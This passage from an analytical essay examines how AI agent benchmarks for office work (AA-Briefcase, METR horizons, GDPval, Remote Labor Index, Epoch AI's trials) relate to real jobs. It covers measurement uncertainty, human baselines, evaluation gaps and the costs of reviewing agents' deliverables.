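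This correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth itself. More relevant to current models is their warning that difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 40 and 100 hours are about equally hard for AI, horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

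The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit results on easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks, because its curve flattens and drops below 80% sooner. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It also finds that four statistical models fit METR's data equally well and agree about the past but diverge strongly about the future.

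In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are very uncertain, because Naam derived the projections from another capability index instead of using horizons that METR had measured, and because the comparison uses the least reliable part of the curve. A large gap is still plausible, since METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when a person grades the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

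The evidence for rapid growth in time horizons on self-contained software tasks is strong. The exact horizon of any current model is much less certain, as is whether horizons measured on software tasks apply to other work.

### Why "multi-week" isn't a horizon of weeks

Comparing the length of AA-Briefcase's multi-week projects with the best software horizon, which is about a week, doesn't show whether the projects are beyond current agents. The weeks in AA-Briefcase are fictional, and Artificial Analysis hasn't published the human completion times that a horizon would require.

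Even with those times, the result would depend on what counts as success. METR's tasks have a score that separates success from failure. An AA-Briefcase deliverable can meet most of its criteria and miss a few. Suppose that every task took a professional 10 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that β is again 0.8. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of tasks at launch, and on the logistic curve this corresponds to a 50% horizon of

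10 / (1/0.03 − 1)^(1/0.8) ≈ 0.13 hours,

or about eight minutes. If graders used a looser standard that half of the deliverables met, the horizon would be 10 hours. The same files would give horizons that differ by a factor of nearly 80. In particular, a rubric pass rate of 56% doesn't mean that a model has reached its 50% horizon, because it is a share of checks and not of completed tasks.

It's also unclear whose time a horizon should be based on. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. For an AA-Briefcase task, that person would have to read hundreds of unfamiliar files. Someone who had worked on the project for a month would already know which market share figure was a draft, and might write the same memo in an hour. A horizon based on the newcomer's time would look impressively long, but it would partly measure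 how fast an agent reads.

Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty in office work. It predicts agents' success well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which it predicted poorly, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In an office, for example, a person needs most of a day to read a 200-page report that an agent can read in a few minutes. An experienced employee knows immediately that a sales manager has to approve an offer, but GPT-6.2 Astra got this wrong in two runs out of three.

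METR distinguishes between having a long time horizon and being able to run a project. In June it judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", although its tests hadn't found the upper limit of what the model could do. Stronger models have come out since, but such a project requires an agent to choose its own goals and work with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. METR's separate tasks and AA-Briefcase's separate runs don't measure either ability.

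### Where the rankings agree and differ

Newer models generally beat older ones on both code and office work. The code and office-work rankings differ more among the best current models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are useful to compare because both ran on several of the same benchmarks in late 2026.

| Benchmark, late 2026 | Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork (programming) | Tests passed | 63.8% | 62.9% |
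| SWE-CoWork (programming) | Assignments completed | 7 of 101 | 8 of 101 |
| DAYJOB healthcare | Attempts meeting every criterion | 24.7% | 11.6% |
| DAYJOB finance | Attempts meeting every criterion | 23.9% | 21.5% |
| OfficeTown | Tasks passed in full | 50.7% | 74.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score about the same on programming. In office work, Claude Opus 5.5 completed about twice as many healthcare attempts, but GPT-6 Astra led by 24 points on OfficeTown. The OfficeTown gap is much too large to be chance, given the benchmark's 406 tasks. The healthcare gap is less certain because it rests on only 50 tasks.

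Anthropic's models do particularly well on AA-Briefcase. The December ratings imply that Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 60% or more of its comparisons with any OpenAI model, but the programming results show no such lead.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon also switch order between APEX-Agents and ORGWorld. Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly ahead on APEX-Agents, within the margins of error, but Claude Fable 5.2 solved eight more of ORGWorld's 56 workdays. This may be because an ORGWorld workday is a full day of linked duties, while APEX-Agents tasks mostly require a single answer. With so few workdays, though, chance could account for much of the reversal.

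The harnesses and grading rules also differ between these benchmarks, so not every reversal reflects a difference in ability. Still, the results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ more between two sets of office tasks than between programming and finance. Someone choosing a model for hospital paperwork would learn more from DAYJOB's healthcare tasks than from a coding score or an average over all office work.

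## How the scores relate to real work

The AA-Briefcase leaderboard compares models only with other models. When Artificial Analysis released the benchmark in June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI in the workplace, praised it but asked where the human score was. In early December, the results page still didn't include one.

### Why 3% isn't necessarily worse than a person

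Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks at launch. Competent professionals also miss things, so they too might fail to meet every criterion on many tasks. On a task with 11 checks, like the public egg-market overview, someone who passed each check 90% of the time would meet all of them in about 31% of attempts. At 80% per check, that falls to 9%.

A good consultant could plausibly miss one check in five. The person who wrote the task knows which chat message matters and which assumptions the rubric requires, but another consultant, faced with hundreds of files, might overlook that message or make a different but defensible choice. Professionals might instead pass nearly every check, in which case 3% is a poor score.

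A fair baseline needs professionals who haven't seen the answers. The task author's own solution would be cheaper to use, but the author wrote the checks to fit it. If three people attempted each of the 91 tasks and each attempt took 10 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, the work would take 2,730 hours, or about 68 forty-hour weeks. Patwardhan and colleagues valued the expert work in GDPval at about $54 an hour. At that rate, the baseline would cost nearly $150,000. They warn that their wage figures probably understate what experienced specialists charge.

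The result would still be imprecise. If 12 people did the work, three on each project, and their completion rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that variation alone would give the average a margin of error of about 6 points either way. A human rate of 8% would then be hard to distinguish from the model's 3%.

The designers would also have to decide whether people may use what they learned in earlier weeks, since the models can't. Assigning a new person to each task would remove that advantage, but few offices work that way. Even METR relied mostly on estimated human times for the longest tasks in its November update.

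### GDPval's comparison with experts

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare models' work with a professional's on 220 tasks, five for each of the 44 occupations. Every model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts judged each one blind, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading a single model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

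Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original 2025 results. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Graders preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called 14% ties.

On these tasks, experts already preferred a model's work to a professional's more often than the reverse. But a preference doesn't show whether either deliverable was good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's version was better. The remaining ratings, nearly half, described work that was usable but weaker than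 the professional's. A model can therefore lose most of its comparisons and still produce mostly usable files.

Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether graders judged the work as a paying customer would or were swayed by its appearance. They also estimate that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. For example, a model asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025 can now look up what happened.

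The 74% also can't be applied to AA-Briefcase. GDPval requests contain the full context, and models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 struggled to work out what was missing. AA-Briefcase tasks depend much more on finding missing context. Brand and Burnham note that the Artificial Analysis version of GDPval leaves out the professionals' deliverables and compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how models compare with professionals.

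### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the AI data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had already paid for. The projects come from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and most require something visual, such as a product animation, a website or an edited video. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours per project, and clients had paid about $600 on average. The freelancers' deliverables are a demanding standard because they were made to satisfy a paying client.

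Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's. In the original test, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, work that Scale AI values at $1,720 of freelance income. By February 2026 the best result was 4%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Much stronger models have come out since, so this figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

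In February 2026, the best models matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval comparisons but only 4% of Remote Labor Index projects. The freelance projects were about four times as long, and the tests differed in other ways. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and lacked much of the necessary software. One of the harnesses used a Linux system, which can't run some programs that freelancers use, including Photoshop. The developers later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

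Scale AI's analysis of failed submissions also suggests that tools were only part of the problem. In 35.7% of failures, the deliverable was incomplete or malformed, such as a truncated video or an empty folder. In 45.6%, the work wasn't good enough for a client to accept. Even if better tools had made every incomplete submission acceptable, an agent with a 2.5% success rate would have reached only about 37%.

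Upwork has since built its own test, the Human+Agent Productivity Index, from 322 jobs that freelancers had completed to their clients' satisfaction. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes how expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and labeled each one critical, important, optional or a "pitfall". An agent must meet every critical criterion to complete a job, but it can presumably miss an optional one. This rule is closer to how clients accept work than one that treats every criterion alike.

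### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work and graded them by the standard it applies to its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

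*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The researchers warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to that point, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

A missed requirement can mislead a colleague who relies on the work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

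Epoch AI published another round in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Epoch again graded six models by hand, and none met the employee standard on any task. When analysing a data centre, however, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to review their own work would probably not have helped.

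The finding of "no model on any task" is less decisive than it sounds. In October, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always understate how useful models are across the whole job. The models also had only one attempt, while employees probably get comments on a draft before their work has to meet the final standard.

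The 17-point gap is uncertain too. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and a model's score typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the gap would be about twice its standard error. The gap would then probably be real, but it could be much larger or smaller on another set of tasks.

AA-Briefcase agrees with the trial better than Epoch's own index does on this point. No OpenAI model is among the top 15 entries on the December leaderboard, so any that Artificial Analysis has rated must be at least 128 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. This agreement is only weak evidence that AA-Briefcase ratings predict useful work, because it rests on a single comparison between two companies.

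| Test | Who graded | Against what | Tasks graded | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | A professional's deliverable | 220 | 74% as good or better (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Three evaluators judging as clients | Work a client had paid for | 240 | 4% as good or better (February 2026) |
| Epoch AI's trial | Epoch AI, by hand | The standard for its employees | 11 in the October round | 82% of the standard on average, no task fully met (November 2026) |
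| AA-Briefcase | Judge models | A rubric, and other models' deliverables | 91 | Every criterion met on 3% of tasks (June 2026) |

These percentages measure different things. An 82% average in Epoch's trial is possible even if no task was finished. A GDPval deliverable can count as a success despite mistakes if the professional's version was no better.

### Activity, setting and work product

Results like these are easy to overinterpret because a benchmark's name often covers much more work than its tasks do. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that designers record four things:

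- The represented activity is the kind of work the task is meant to stand for, such as analysis, design or record-keeping. Hua and colleagues derive 18 such activities from descriptions of jobs in a US government database.
- The tested setting covers the materials and tools the agent gets, its role, and the point in the work at which it starts.
- The required work product is what the agent has to leave behind for the next person or system, including any sources that person needs to check it.
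- The evaluated result is the part of that product that the grading actually covers.

One of Hua and colleagues' examples comes from APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark of software engineering tasks. The agent has to write a program that uploads a list of users to online storage. Six tests check that the program runs and puts a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded users with the original list. The researchers wrote three faulty versions of the program. One uploaded invented users, another uploaded only the first user, and the third scrambled the email addresses. All three passed every test, but failed after the researchers added a single check that compared the two lists.

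They then examined all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13, a deliverable could alter content from the source data and still pass.

Hua and colleagues call an unchecked requirement an evaluation gap when it comes from the task itself or from the benchmark's own claims. The designers should then add a check or claim less. If the requirement comes only from how people do the work elsewhere, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what the benchmark set out to measure, but readers shouldn't extend it further. One GDPval task asks for a tool to assess the risk of giving grants to particular applicants. The request explicitly requires the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public rubric doesn't check this, so the omission is an evaluation gap. In practice, somebody would also have to approve the tool and file it, but neither the task nor GDPval's claims include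 those steps, so leaving them out is a scope boundary.

The egg-market overview in AA-Briefcase is an example of analysis, which Hua and colleagues define as turning evidence into a supported finding. The agent works from a closed folder of project files and has no one to consult. It must produce a one-page document with figures a buyer could rely on. The grading is narrower, consisting of 11 rubric checks and two kinds of comparison with other models' overviews.

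At least one difference between the product a task requires and the result that is graded is an evaluation gap. Artificial Analysis says the rubric tests whether a model used the correct evidence, but the judge can't confirm this without the source files. The lack of continuity between weeks is harder to classify. The launch article describes a workflow that the agent "works through in sequence", which suggests that continuity is part of the claim, but it also explains that the runs are separate. It seems fairer to treat the missing continuity as a limit of the benchmark's scope than as an evaluation gap, as long as people who quote the scores mention it.

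### How AA-Briefcase differs from the job

The setting of an AA-Briefcase task differs in four ways from that of the same assignment in an office, and the effects of these differences don't all go in the same direction.

| What AA-Briefcase does | Compared with the job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no internet access | Probably easier | The agent knows that the answer has to be in the folder |
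| Allows no questions to colleagues | Harder for a person, probably easier for current agents | A person would ask; agents often handle colleagues badly |
| Allows no revision after feedback | Harder | Graders treat a first draft as final |
| Names the output files | Easier | The agent doesn't have to decide what to produce |

An agent working offline can't check an exchange rate or read a regulation that the files only mention. But the designers had to make every task solvable without the internet, so the agent never has to decide whether to keep looking elsewhere. In an office, the search isn't limited to the files provided, and it may turn up web sources that are wrong or outdated.

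The effect of the ban on questions is the hardest to assess. An employee can often settle a contradiction with one message. But asking is also a skill, and agents in SWE-CoWork often failed to get requirements from their simulated colleagues. AA-Briefcase puts the facts in files, so this weakness doesn't lower agents' scores there. The ban is also a problem for a human baseline, because it would handicap the people and help the models.

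AA-Briefcase gives agents no feedback, so its grading is stricter than most managers' would be. A manager who received an otherwise good presentation with last month's budget in it would normally send it back for correction, not record a failure. One round of feedback and revision helped only modestly in *Continual Learning Exam*, but the gain on AA-Briefcase could be larger, because many deliverables there fail only some of their checks. Submitting only once also makes the benchmark easier than real work in some ways, because the agent never has to defend its reasoning or deal with a client who has changed their mind.

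When a task names the files to produce, the agent doesn't have to decide what form the work should take, a decision that often determines whether office work is useful. Someone who asks for "something on the egg market" may need a one-page summary for a meeting, a spreadsheet for a valuation, or just a phone call. The DAYJOB request for "a brief document" leaves more of this decision to the agent.

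AA-Briefcase's assignments are probably easier than the same work would be in an office, and its grading is probably stricter. A near-perfect score would therefore not show that a model could take over the job. A model with a low score could still save an employee a good deal of time if its drafts are quick enough to check and correct.

### The price of a run

At launch, Artificial Analysis estimated that Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, about 800 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost about $0.04. None of the cheapest models scored close to the leaders. GLM-5.2 offered one of the better compromises between cost and score. It cost less than a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and was rated about 90 points lower, so it would be expected to win about 37% of comparisons between the two.

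Run times, such as the 24 minutes per task for Claude Opus 4.8, depend partly on how Artificial Analysis calculates them. The company reported about 20 minutes for GLM-5.2 in the launch article and 16.3 minutes six days later.

Launch prices also go out of date quickly. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found the price of a given level of AI performance falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. But newer models aren't always cheaper to run. Kimi K3 cost roughly ten times as much to run as Kimi K2.6.

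Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If it wrote as much per task as Claude Fable 5 did at launch, about 139,000 tokens, the output would cost $5.56. The total would be higher because the model also reads the files and its own earlier steps, which are billed as input. Customers can pay twice the price to get output 2.5 times as fast.

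### What a fair cost comparison includes

A run that costs a few dollars looks very cheap next to a day of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 could produce a GDPval deliverable 90 times as fast as an expert and at 1/474 of the cost, but that calculation holds only if every deliverable is usable and nobody checks it.

They therefore also considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

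C = M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the cost of the run, R is the cost of the review, H is the cost of an expert doing the task unaided, and w is the chance that the deliverable is good enough. On average, an expert's work cost $361 and took 404 minutes, and a review cost $86 and took 109 minutes. For w, the researchers used the share of comparisons that the model won, which was 39% for GPT-5. The expected cost is then about $307, so the saving shrinks from a factor of 474 to a factor of 1.18. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, trying the model first cost more than not using it.

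Using a model saves money only if

w > (M + R) / H.

The review and labour costs for AA-Briefcase are unknown, but GDPval's illustrate how much the price of a run matters. To save money, the model would need at least 32% of its deliverables to be good enough at $31 per run, and 24% at $0.04. An 800-fold difference in price changes the threshold by less than nine percentage points because the review costs more than either run. Speed matters even less. If a run takes 24 minutes, the model saves time when more than 33% of deliverables are good enough, and halving the run time lowers this threshold only to 30%.

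A model with a low all-criteria rate can still save money, because an expert can often repair a flawed deliverable instead of starting again. Suppose a run costs $31 and only 3% of deliverables need no correction. If the expert redoes all the others, the average cost is $467 per task, compared with $361 for doing the work unaided. If repairs take 30% as much work as starting from scratch, the average falls to about $222. Whether the model is worth using then depends mainly on how easily people can fix its mistakes, which neither a rubric pass rate nor an Elo rating measures.

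Reviewers have to find the mistakes first. A GDPval reviewer has a request and a handful of reference files, but someone checking an AA-Briefcase deliverable may have to search thousands of Slack messages to learn that a market share figure is only a draft. A person who has worked on the project could do this quickly, but for anyone else, a proper review might take almost as long as the task.

Mistakes the reviewer misses add another cost. If there is a 2% chance that an undetected error leads to a $20,000 loss, the expected cost is $400, more than the expert's fee in the GDPval example. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes. People also make expensive mistakes, so a fair comparison would count only the difference in risk between the two ways of working.

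Other omissions in the GDPval analysis make models look worse than they should. It leaves out the review of the expert's own work, although offices often review that too. It also assumes that a person who tries the model several times doesn't learn to write better requests or review the results faster.

Brand and Burnham expect progress on benchmarks like these to shift professional work towards planning, delegating and checking, much as coding agents have done for programmers. That makes the time people spend checking and repairing agents' work important to measure. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis could time professionals as they bring a sample of the agents' deliverables up to a standard they would send to a client. Dividing that time by how long other professionals took to do the same tasks unaided would also give a version of the human comparison that Mollick asked for.
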